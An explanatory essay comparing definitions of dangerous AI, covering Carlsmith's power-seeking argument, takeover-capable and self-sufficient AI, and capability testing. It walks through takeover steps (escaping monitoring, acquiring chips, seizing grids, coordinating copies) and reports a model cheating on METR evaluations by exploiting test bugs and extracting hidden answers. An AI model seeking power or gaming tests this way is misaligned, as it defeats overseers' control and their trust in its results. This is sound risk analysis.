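Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply towns A and B, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only town A during certain storms. This harms town B, but it threatens nobody else unless the AI also tries to gain power or resists correction. The table shows what happens to the argument if the AI doesn't meet one of the conditions.

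| Missing condition | What the grid AI does in a storm | Step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic planning | Follows a fixed habit of cutting off town B | 2 |
| Strategic awareness | Plans how to route electricity to town A, but has no idea that engineers could replace it | 4 |
| Advanced capability | Tries to lock the engineers out, but they notice and stop it | 6 |
| None | Might lock them out and copy itself to other computers before they notice | None, if the other steps hold |

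An OpenAI experiment shows that AIs can learn to control resources without being asked to. Two teams of AIs played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, the seekers learned to climb in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away before the search began. Carlsmith cites this as a rudimentary case of AIs discovering the value of resources, but he says it is unclear how much planning they did. If they did very little, the experiment suggests that a system can take control of resources without meeting his second condition.

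Step 5 is the weakest. The grid AI might never consider plans that involve gaining power, perhaps because its trainers had penalised every such attempt they saw. Carlsmith accepts this possibility but thinks it would be delicate to arrange, because the AI would have to keep overlooking something it could tell was useful from its own models. People have also tried to prove mathematically that most goals lead to power-seeking. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues that two of these attempts, one by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares and the other by Alexander Turner and colleagues, do not prove enough to support the argument.

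Another objection is that most people can plan and understand power, yet do not spend their lives pursuing it. Carlsmith replies that whether people seek power depends on how hard it is to get. Few people devote themselves to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

In a later essay he builds that cost into the argument. Carlsmith (2025), in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, says his earlier account of why goals lead to power-seeking was "too amorphous", because having *some* reason to seek power is not the same as having enough reason overall. He adds several conditions:

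- Planning actually drives the system's behaviour, and it sticks to a plan for long enough to carry it out.
- The plans it considers include some that involve seizing power.
- It cares about outcomes far enough ahead to gain power and then use it. An AI that has ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into more computers.
- Seizing power looks better to it than its best alternative.

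One way to write the last condition is

$$p\,(A - I) + (1 - p)\,F > N$$

- $p$ is the chance that the attempt succeeds.
- $A$ is how much the system values the power it would gain, which Carlsmith calls "ambition".
- $I$ is how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, its "inhibition".
- $F$ is the value it places on trying and failing.
- $N$ is the value of its best alternative.

Carlsmith illustrates the choice with an employee who could steal $10 million from her company, has a 50% chance of getting away with it, and would have to lie and then go on the run. If we invent values of 120 for $A$, 20 for $I$, −200 for $F$ and 20 for $N$, stealing is worth (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × −200) = −50 to her. This is less than $N$, so she stays honest. She would steal if her chance of success were above about 73%. If the company's security got worse and her chance rose to 95%, stealing would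 be worth 85 and she would do it, even though her character and skills had not changed.

Two copies of the same AI could differ in the same way if one faced better security. Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet the conditions about planning and long-term aims, because good AI employees would need to meet them. He thinks existing agents already meet many of these conditions. He is much less sure that seizing power would look like the better option, even to a superintelligence.

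### How the capability condition affects the probabilities

Carlsmith's 2021 report turns his argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070. He gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use (40%).
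4. Some of the systems in use seek power in such ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

Multiplying the six gives

$$0.65 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

or about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He had already warned that the numbers were unstable: when he tried low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%.

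A less demanding definition of advanced capability would make premise 1 more likely, because developers could meet it sooner. It would make several later premises less likely, because weaker systems are easier to control and less able to turn local damage into global disempowerment. The table compares Carlsmith's numbers with invented numbers for two other definitions. The less demanding one requires systems to match a typical professional at some tasks that bring power. The other is Carlsmith's stricter threshold, which requires machines to do roughly any task better and more cheaply than people.

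| Premise | Lower bar | Carlsmith's condition | Higher bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build them | 95% | 65% | 45% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3. Safe ones much harder to build | 35% | 40% | 45% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 35% | 40% | 45% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5.3% | 5.1% | 4.8% |

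The totals are close because the changes in the premises' probabilities largely cancel out. The total for the lower bar must also be at least as high as the total for the higher one. Every system that passes the higher bar also passes the lower one, so lowering the bar can only add ways for a qualifying system to cause a catastrophe. This holds only approximately for Carlsmith's argument, because his premises leave out some of those ways. Anyone who lowers the bar and gets a much smaller total has probably reduced the probabilities of the later premises too much.

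If premise 1 uses the lower bar and the other premises use the higher one, the result is about 10%, twice what any of the three definitions supports when used throughout.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) uses a different set of three properties, one for each letter of AGI: autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He argues that the most acute risks come from systems with a high degree of all three, a combination he thought only humans had in early 2025.

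Aguirre's "intelligence" is close to Carlsmith's advanced capability, but the other properties match less well. Carlsmith does not require generality, and Aguirre does not list strategic awareness separately. Autonomy also differs from planning. An AI that drafts an elaborate plan to reach its own goal, but needs a person to approve every step, plans a great deal and has little autonomy. The two definitions therefore disagree about some systems:

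| System | Does it meet Carlsmith's three conditions? | Does it have all three of Aguirre's properties? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | No, it knows about roads but not about power | No, it is autonomous but narrow |
| Superhuman hacking agent that understands what power would bring | Yes | No, if it can do little else |
| Superhuman adviser that plans its answers to serve a goal of its own | Yes, if it understands power | No, because people take all the actions |
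| AI that runs a company unaided, better than any human could | Almost certainly | Yes |

The adviser is the most worrying case on which they disagree, because it could gain power by giving advice that people follow. Aguirre describes how even good advice could lead to this. A chief executive or military commander whose AI is repeatedly right may end up doing little more than clicking "yes, go ahead". The human still formally makes every decision, so the system looks less autonomous than it is.

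The protection a missing property gives is also easily lost. Aguirre says that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Developers already turn language models into agents by adding software that lets the models carry out actions. If a company sold a model without autonomy, a customer could therefore add it within a day.

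Aguirre chose his properties mainly for regulation. He would make developers of systems with all three strictly liable, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. Developers who could show that one property was missing would face the ordinary rules. Autonomy suits this purpose better than agentic planning because a court can more easily determine whether a person approved an action than whether a neural network was planning.

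### Two meanings of "internal"

A system's "internal capabilities" can mean the things it is able to do, such as finding a route to a goal, or the mechanisms that let it do them, such as a search through possible routes. In principle, a system could have the ability without that mechanism. For example, a machine could read its actions from an enormous lookup table that lists every situation it could meet and the action a brilliant planner would take in each. It would behave exactly like the planner without ever comparing two plans.

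The lookup-table machine can plan if planning is defined as an ability but not if it is defined as a mechanism, so a critic could say that the machine falls outside any definition that requires planning. Carlsmith avoids this problem by also counting anything close enough to planning that the difference would not affect predictions. If the table's entry for an approaching engineer is to disable the off-switch, the machine will disable it, whether or not the process is called planning.

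Nobody could build the full table. Even if a situation consisted of only 300 yes-or-no facts, the table would need $2^{300}$ entries, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real systems have to produce their behaviour from something much smaller, and the mechanism they use affects what they do in situations that nobody has tested.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022), who founded the research group AI Impacts, imagines a robot that someone could actually build. It has a huge number of reflexes of the form "if X, then Y", such as "if in the hallway, move north". With enough of them, it might tidy a house as reliably as a robot that plans, and observing the two there would not tell them apart. But in an unfamiliar house, only the robot that plans would look for a new way to get the job done. The robot made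 of reflexes would also disable an off-switch only if one of its reflexes happened to do so.

Ngo discussed the same distinction with a reader, Linch, in the comments on his report. Legg and Hutter define intelligence purely by success, while Ngo prefers a definition based on processes such as planning and abstraction. He thinks such a definition would be more useful even if both ranked every possible agent in the same order, because it would help people think about how AGI works. Linch was more interested in cases where the two rankings differ. That focus seems better suited to questions of risk, since the robots in the unfamiliar house are one of those cases.

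Carlsmith notes that a language model might be able to plan without planning driving its behaviour. For example, a model could write a detailed plan for seizing power when a researcher asks for one, but never use such plans to choose what it does. A test of how well the model plans would therefore not show whether planning drives its behaviour.

### Whether "goal-directed" means one thing

Grace used her robot to argue that the word "goal-directed" is ambiguous. Companies want AIs that pursue goals, because an AI that works out how to reach an objective saves its users effort. The argument for catastrophe depends on AIs pursuing goals so consistently that they would try to control everything that might help achieve them. Grace doubts that these are the same property.

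The second kind is clearest in a *utility maximiser*, which always does whatever scores best on one fixed measure of value. No physical system can be a perfect one, because the calculations would take too long. Grace calls everything that falls short a "pseudo-agent" and describes a rough spectrum. It starts with a thermostat, moves to one that also opens windows, and nears the other end with one that upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

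Economic pressure may favour the middle of this spectrum. If strong maximisers tend to do damage whenever their instructions are slightly wrong, customers have a reason to avoid them. Grace points out that employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. An AI could make Walmart more profitable by forecasting demand and planning strategy, without ever considering manipulating everyone's brains, because it was built to behave like someone who runs a shop well. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also leaves open whether advanced AI will be agentic by default or more like a tool.

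Grace's objection also applies to Carlsmith's conditions, although he can reply that he never assumed utility maximisation. His argument assumes that a system will by default seek power if power would serve its objective and the system can see this. He admits that a weak form of planning might not justify that prediction, and that people could shift from a weak form to a strong one during the argument. Proving that companies will build planners therefore doesn't answer Grace unless those planners look for new routes to power.

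The objection has limits. Grace places humans well short of maximisers but says they are enough like them "to be alarming", and people have seized countries without following any consistent measure of value. A system equally far from being a maximiser could still be dangerous if it took a few large opportunities. As Grace says, how far along the spectrum the danger begins is an empirical question. Ngo's traits may help answer it, because whether a system considers unusual plans or cares about distant effects is a narrower question than whether it is goal-directed.

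### Catastrophe without agency

All these definitions require the AI to do some planning or to act independently, but people could do the planning and direct its actions. Suppose an intelligence agency has an AI with extraordinary skill at hacking and manipulation that never chooses its own goals. Officials tell it which governments to infiltrate and when to act or hide, then use the results to take control of other countries. The makers of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, likewise set its aims and did the planning. If much more capable tools arrive before AIs that plan well, this kind of catastrophe could come first.

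The officials and the AI together meet all of Carlsmith's conditions, just as his modular chief executive does, but counting them as one system makes the definition much less useful. Almost any powerful tool meets the conditions once a person with a plan uses it, and safety methods that work on an AI's objectives would not change the officials' objectives. Carlsmith's own answer is to limit his argument to unintended power-seeking by AI, which leaves out cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people.

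He also argues that systems that don't seek power are easier to deal with when they go wrong. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, and people can usually notice it and contain it before it becomes an existential threat. This is a good reply when the harm is accidental, but it fails when people are directing the AI, because they will hide what they are doing and resist attempts to stop them.

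Some defences are easier when people direct the AI. These people have to communicate with each other and with the AI, which leaves evidence, and they can supervise only so many systems at once. Governments can also use familiar tools against them, such as criminal law and limits on who has access to the most capable models. These tools don't depend on knowing how to give AI the right goals.

Arbital's method can accommodate this case because it allows different definitions for different dangers. A system needs planning and strategic awareness to resist shutdown, but misuse requires only that it be skilled enough at a dangerous task and that someone be willing to exploit it. Aguirre makes a similar exception to his rule when he suggests that an expert virology AI should probably face stricter regulation even if it is narrow and passive.

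## Defining dangerous systems by what they could do in the world

A virology AI that never acts on its own initiative is dangerous because of what someone could do with it. An outcome-based definition identifies dangerous systems by the effects they could have in the world and leaves open how they think. The main versions differ in how extreme the outcome has to be and in how much they depend on what people do to prevent it.

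### Transformative AI, superpowers and decisive advantage

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" to help a charitable funder, the Open Philanthropy Project, decide what to support. Roughly, it is AI that brings about a change at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed version, which an AI meets if it fits any of these descriptions:

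- It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit with driving such a change.
- It could do the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016, or more than half of all wages, at about the cost of employing people.
- It is a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons that becomes advanced enough to drive such a change itself.

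Karnofsky wanted a broader term than "superintelligence" because an AI that sped up a few important sciences could transform the world and still be useless at most of what people do. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that in 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, used purely economic terms to discuss machines that could replace people in organisations.

Transformative AI need not be dangerous, since an AI that cured most diseases might qualify. People also cannot always be certain that an AI is transformative when it is released. Karnofsky says, for example, that whether a major advance in surveillance would count depends on its later effects.

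Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses terms more directly related to the danger. It lists six "cognitive superpowers": improving AI, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. An AI has one of these only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. An AI could therefore lose its hacking superpower without changing, if everyone else's security improved enough. Bostrom thought an AI with the first superpower could use it to acquire the other five.

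A system with enough of these might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines this as superiority that would enable an agent "to unilaterally control most of the resources of the universe". Bostrom's book describes it as dominating the world, which is a lower bar. The glossary also includes his "wise-singleton sustainability threshold", the set of abilities with which a patient and careful agent could colonise much of the reachable universe *if nobody opposed it*. A united and very patient human civilisation might well meet this threshold, because it would not face opposition from other people, which is much of what makes a decisive strategic advantage hard to gain.

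### Takeover-capable, independent or self-sufficient

"Superintelligence" has recently become a marketing word for systems that are very good at some tasks. A writer on LessWrong therefore proposed the term "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI that could outthink humanity as a whole. The writer chose a clumsy name so that nobody would want to use it for anything else. One reader objected that "overwhelming" does not describe a degree of intelligence, since whether an AI overwhelms people also depends on their countermeasures. The writer saw this as an advantage, because people can avoid being overwhelmed either by not building such powerful AI or by making civilisation more robust.

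Another reader suggested "takeover-capable AI", which doesn't mention superintelligence. People have conquered large parts of the world while being cleverer than those around them in only a few ways. An AI might also take over without being smarter than all of humanity if people managed to use only a fraction of their strength against it.

The LessWrong user jrincayc uses "independence-gaining" AGI to mean AI that could get the energy and hardware it needs without further help from people. On today's internet, such an AI might do paid work and order computer parts by mail. With only the technology of the 1800s, it might have to mine coal and build a steam engine to drive a mechanical computer. jrincayc is fairly certain that an accident with such an AI was possible by 2010, and perhaps by about 1985. The definition allows a threshold that low, though few people would set it there.

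In Planned Obsolescence, her newsletter about the future of AI, Ajeya Cotra proposes a more demanding milestone, a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AIs and the chips, power stations, factories and robots they need to keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At the start of 2026 she thought this might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. She had considered forecasting when AIs could take over the world if they worked together, but found that more confusing, partly because it is unclear what counts as a takeover.

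Self-sufficiency has a direct connection with extinction, because AIs that killed everyone before achieving it would soon break down themselves. But Cotra accepts that AIs might control the world while still relying on people for physical work. The terms can therefore classify the same situation differently:

| Situation | Independence-gaining | Takeover-capable | Self-sufficient population |
|---|---|---|---|
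| An AI earns money online and rents its own servers, but can do little else | Yes, if it may buy what it needs from people | No | No |
| An AI could seize control of armies and governments, but people would still have to run the power stations | Arguably | Yes | No |
| AIs run mines, chip factories and power stations on an island that people could easily bomb | Yes | No | Yes |

### The same model in two worlds

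Whether an AI could take over depends on its abilities, its resources (such as chips, money and access to other systems) and the defences around it. The table compares one model in two worlds. The numbers are invented, and each applies only if the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Chance with weak defences | Chance with strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| It escapes its developer's monitoring | 80% | 20% |
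| It gets enough chips and money to run many copies | 70% | 30% |
| It gains control of something decisive, such as power grids or weapons | 50% | 10% |
| It keeps control when people fight back | 60% | 20% |
| All four | 16.8% | 0.12% |

If "takeover-capable" means having at least a 10% chance of success, the model qualifies in the first world but not in the second, even though its abilities are identical in both. The second world might have better monitors, companies that check who is renting their chips, power grids that engineers can run by hand, and governments that have rehearsed what to do. Together these make a takeover 140 times less likely, although they don't make any single step impossible.

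A model's resources also affect its chances. If the developer in the well-defended world had already given the model all the chips and money it needed, the second step would be certain, and the overall chance would rise from 0.12% to 0.4%. Against the same defences, a more capable successor might have chances of 70%, 70%, 50% and 50% at the four steps, or about 12% overall, which would make it takeover-capable. Anyone who relies on defences has to keep improving them for as long as developers keep improving AI.

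Defences also affect whether an AI would try to seize power, since Carlsmith's condition for trying depends on the chance of success. An AI with a 0.12% chance would try only if it valued power enormously or had almost nothing to lose, while a wider range of AIs might try if the chance were 16.8%.

### Many copies acting together

A developer may run a million copies of a model, none of which could take over alone. If each attempt has a 0.12% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is

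$$1 - 0.9988^{100} \approx 11\%$$

Real attempts would not be independent. The first failure would alert people, which should make later attempts harder. But copies that cooperated could divide the work, with some looking for security flaws while others earned money or persuaded officials to help. This might work far better than a hundred separate attempts.

It is also unclear whether one system means a single run of a program, every copy that one company owns, or every copy anywhere. For judging danger, the sensible choice is to count whatever can coordinate as one system. The extreme case is what Bostrom, cited by AI Impacts, calls a "collective superintelligence", in which many smaller intellects together vastly outperform any existing mind or organisation in many general fields. The most cautious estimate would compare the combined ability of all AIs with the part of humanity's ability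 that people manage to coordinate, which is usually much less than the whole.

The copies could gain influence by nudging one decision after another while remaining useful, without ever attempting anything that looks like a takeover. *Nice ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* argues, with moderate confidence, that even a fairly smooth transition to advanced AI would end badly for ordinary humans within decades unless the safeguards were perfect. The term "takeover-capable" fits this scenario poorly because there may be no attempt whose chance of success anyone could estimate, and no date on which people lost control.

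### AI that could build something worse

An AI that nobody can control requires different precautions from one that could build such an AI. Monitoring and restrictions can't make an uncontrollable AI safe, so developers would have to avoid building it or be justifiably confident about its goals before they ran it. People may still be able to control an AI that could build an uncontrollable one, provided they limit the resources it can use and check what it builds.

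Suppose that training an uncontrollable AI takes 100,000 chips for a year. A weaker AI that stole 1,000 chips would need 100 years to do it, so guarding large data centres would be a good defence. But if the weaker AI found a training method 100 times as efficient, it could finish in a year with the same 1,000 chips. Guarding large data centres therefore works only while the AI is not too good at AI research.

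A company might also supply the chips willingly because it wants a better model, in which case controls against theft would not help. The company would need a separate rule about which successors its AI may design, and people who understood the designs well enough to enforce it.

This is a reason to track the ability to do AI research separately from the ability to take over. Toner (2026), in *The term AGI is almost useless*, recommends that anyone predicting a sudden change name the milestone they expect to cause it. One of her examples is fully automated AI research and development. People can track a company's progress toward that milestone by looking at how much of the work its staff still do, whereas a failed takeover might be the first clear sign that an AI was close to being able to take over.

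### True by definition

The claim that takeover-capable AI could take over is true by definition. Defining the system by its power therefore makes the fourth premise of the risk argument, that the AI would prevail if it came into conflict with humanity, almost impossible to deny. But a proponent still has to show that developers will build an AI that could overcome the defences people have by then, and that it would use its power against humanity.

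Evidence about AI's abilities supports only part of the case that AI might attempt a takeover and be able to succeed. If there were an 80% chance that developers build AI better than any human at strategy, hacking and persuasion, and a 25% chance that such an AI could overcome the defences it faced, the chance of their building takeover-capable AI in this way would be 80% × 25% = 20%. If there were then a 30% chance that this AI would try to take over, the chance of an attempt by an AI able to succeed would be 6%. Someone who treats every new record in mathematics or programming as a step towards takeover-capable AI has good evidence about the 80% but very little about the other two numbers.

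Definitions of intelligence can cause a similar confusion. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) points out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin could do what he did largely because he controlled a state. Similarly, a mediocre program could cause a catastrophe if a government put it in charge of nuclear weapons. Control of the weapons would make the program dangerous but not superintelligent.

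### Judging the danger in advance

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that advanced AI will have no moment like the explosion of the first atomic bomb, which showed its builders that they had succeeded. They say that a definition based on impact describes the state of the world as well as the AI, so testing a system alone in a laboratory cannot show whether it qualifies. For instance, an AI might know enough to replace a medical researcher, but it couldn't do the job if society refused to let AI run large experiments on people. They conclude that such definitions are useless in practice because nobody can apply them until the effects have appeared.

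Researchers can gather evidence about whether an AI could take over before it does so, much as engineers can estimate how much weight a bridge will bear by understanding the materials and testing the parts. Researchers can test the AI's skill at hacking, and governments can hold exercises to find weaknesses in their defences.

Bridge engineers, though, can also study the many bridges that have collapsed, while nobody has seen an AI take over. In the two-worlds example, researchers might be able to run many safe simulations and get a reasonably good estimate of the chance that a model escapes monitoring. They would have much less evidence about the last step, which depends on how governments and the public would respond to something that has never happened.

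### Whether people can limit AI's power

Narayanan and Kapoor think many discussions of AI risk confuse *capability*, how well a system solves the tasks it is set, with *power*, its ability to change its environment. Unlike capability, which is a property of the system, power depends on what people let the system do. Their example is the description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. It begins with capabilities such as proving unsolved theorems and writing good novels, then moves on to acting on the internet, ordering materials and giving people directions. A developer could build an AI that can do everything in the first group and not let it do anything in the second.

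They make the broader case in a longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have made it harder to think clearly about AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). According to a summary of the essay, they propose controls including auditing, monitoring, circuit breakers (which stop a system automatically when something goes wrong) and "least privilege" (giving a program access only to what its task requires). They expect companies to want such controls for business reasons and think regulators should step in where that is not enough. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, reports that they expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's jobs.

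They and the people who worry about takeover-capable AI agree that danger depends on a system's resources and surroundings as well as its abilities. Least privilege is one way to lower the chances in the two-worlds table without making the model less capable. The two sides disagree about whether people will keep AI's power limited, and whether a sufficiently capable AI could gain power that nobody had given it.

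History gives some reason to doubt that people will keep AI's power limited. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, points out that people already let guided missiles make life-and-death decisions. Trading programs contributed to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if its leaders had been killed. Nielsen also doubts that people could simply switch off an ASI they had come to depend on, just as it would be hard to switch off Facebook even if most people agreed that it did more harm than good.

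People can also give AI a lot of power without giving it any formal authority, as Aguirre's chief executive does by clicking "yes, go ahead". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* describes an interview in which Narayanan himself seems to foresee chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI.

The line between capability and power is less sharp than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, because an AI can use capabilities such as hacking and persuasion to gain access that nobody granted it. If an AI is only allowed to exchange messages with one employee, its power includes whatever it can persuade that employee to do. Least privilege is still worthwhile, because an AI that starts with almost no access has to succeed at more steps and risks discovery at each one.

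Narayanan has another reason to think people will have time to react. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Cotra, he says AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks in real organisations, which limits how fast it can improve. Cotra asks whether AI might instead transfer skills from areas where training data is easy to collect. If Narayanan is right, an AI would probably need practice at running organisations or manipulating officials before it was good at either, and people might notice its early mistakes. But an AI trained mostly on simulations could be good at both the first time it tried if skills transfer well.

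Narayanan and Kapoor admit they could be wrong about how fast AI can improve itself, and they recommend early-warning systems for such improvement. But O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that even recursive self-improvement would probably follow the usual pattern of slow adoption, and that safety doesn't require extraordinary steps such as pausing AI. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect the economy to change gradually, but a weaker reason to expect safety, because an AI that has escaped its developer's control does not have to wait for companies to adopt it.

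### Power in anyone's hands

Nielsen thinks how much destructive power ASI would make available matters more than whether people or machines are in control. He builds on Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, the idea that there may be a cheap, easy-to-make technology that could end civilisation. Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows whether one exists, but an ASI might find in a few years what human scientists would have taken centuries to discover or never found.

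Nielsen's main example is a doomsday cult that asks an ASI to design a deadly virus. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including some with scientific training. It made chemical weapons, and its attacks killed dozens of people. Nielsen argues that ASI would give groups like this the competence they have mostly lacked.

Developers train models to refuse such requests, but other people can undo that training. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to modify a freely available model to be far more helpful with dangerous pathogens. Even good safeguards may not be enough if very many people have access. If a billion people could use an ASI and one in 100 million wanted to cause a catastrophe, there would be ten such people, and safeguards that stopped 90% of them would still leave one.

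This argument makes the spread of AI less reassuring than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. They doubt that any country could gain a lasting decisive advantage, because hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI and rivals catch up quickly. If Nielsen is right, the same spread of knowledge puts a recipe for ruin within reach of many more people.

Nielsen fears that many alignment researchers at AI companies have made extinction more likely, although he says he desperately hopes he is wrong. Training models on human feedback made ChatGPT much more polite, which helped make it popular, and its popularity helped start a race to build ASI. He thinks alignment may be necessary, but he compares concentrating on it alone to a swimmer training only their arms for the Olympics.

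An obvious reply is that defenders need alignment too, because they would want ASI's help to detect new diseases and develop vaccines but could not safely accept it from a system they didn't trust. Nielsen grants that keeping control of ASI may well be helpful. Whether alignment research does more good than harm therefore depends on how much it speeds up dangerous AI compared with how much it helps defenders, and he does not try to measure either.

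Another reply is that societies have coped with growing destructive power before. Someone in 5000 BC who heard that individuals would one day have a thousand times more destructive power might have predicted ruin, but people developed laws, courts and better governments. Nielsen raises this objection and expects the usual approach of fixing problems as they appear to work well in the short term. He thinks this approach will probably fail later because AI is advancing much faster than governance and because some attacks may be much easier to carry out than to stop.

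According to the summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor would put resilience ahead of restricting who can have advanced AI, because restrictions concentrate power and create single points of failure. Nielsen also wants stronger defences outside the AI companies, but he thinks societies must keep recipes for ruin from spreading too. The right balance depends partly on the kind of attack. A city can prepare for a cyberattack by keeping manual controls for its water supply, but if a virus spread faster than anyone could make a vaccine, preventing its release would matter far more than recovering afterwards.

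## Testing whether AI systems have the dangerous capabilities

To restrict a dangerous AI before it causes harm, people have to find out what it can do while its developer still controls it. A property-based definition should make this easier, because testing for skill at hacking or planning is a narrower task than testing for superiority at everything. By late 2026, tests could show that models were improving quickly, but rarely whether a particular model had crossed a threshold.

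### Planning and the length of tasks

The best-known measure related to planning comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a *time horizon*, the length of task that it should complete with a given reliability. The length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. METR works it out in four steps:

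1. It collects tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark automatically.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do many of them and records how long the successful attempts take.
3. It runs the model six times on each task.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, then reads off the time at which that chance is 50% or 80%.

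The curve has roughly this form:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of $h \times 0.25^{1/\beta}$. For a model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours, the 80% horizon is 2 hours if $\beta$ is 1 and 30 minutes if $\beta$ is 0.5.

The professionals METR times are new to the project, so an experienced employee would often be faster, and a model with an 8-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of anybody's job. By a long task, METR means connected work, such as debugging a complex system where each repair exposes another problem. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. The horizon is relevant to planning because the model has to keep pursuing a goal while changing its approach. It is indirect evidence, though,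 since a model can also fail a long task because it lacks one piece of knowledge.

The measure has been less reliable for the strongest models. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31. By May it was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. Adding harder tasks takes a lot of skilled work, since timing two experts on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours.

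When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended mostly on how it treated cheating. The model exploited bugs in the tests and used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

| How METR counts runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
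|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Far outside the range the tasks can measure |

METR did not regard any of these numbers as robust. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants working software, but less sense for judging danger. A model that finds a route to its goal that the testers had ruled out has shown some of the planning ability that people worry about.

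The same proportional increase in time horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Counting the doublings left before a model reaches a dangerous horizon could be misleading.

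Performance on real work may be far lower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Some of the gap may come from impossible requests, as Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of employees' requests were impossible, no model could reach 80% at any task length. But METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check.

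Whether a model counts as able to plan for days or only for minutes depends on which tasks it is given, how reliably it must succeed and how testers treat cheating. Carlsmith's planning condition sets no minimum length. A sensible minimum would depend on the plan, because an AI might need an hour to copy itself to another computer but years to gain control of a government.

### Awareness of its own situation

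*Situational awareness* is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as that it is an AI, that somebody is testing it, or that its computer has internet access. Strategic awareness, as Carlsmith uses the term, is about understanding power. An AI that did not know it ran on computers people could switch off would find it hard to work out what losing power would mean for it, so tests of situational awareness are relevant to strategic awareness but do not establish it.

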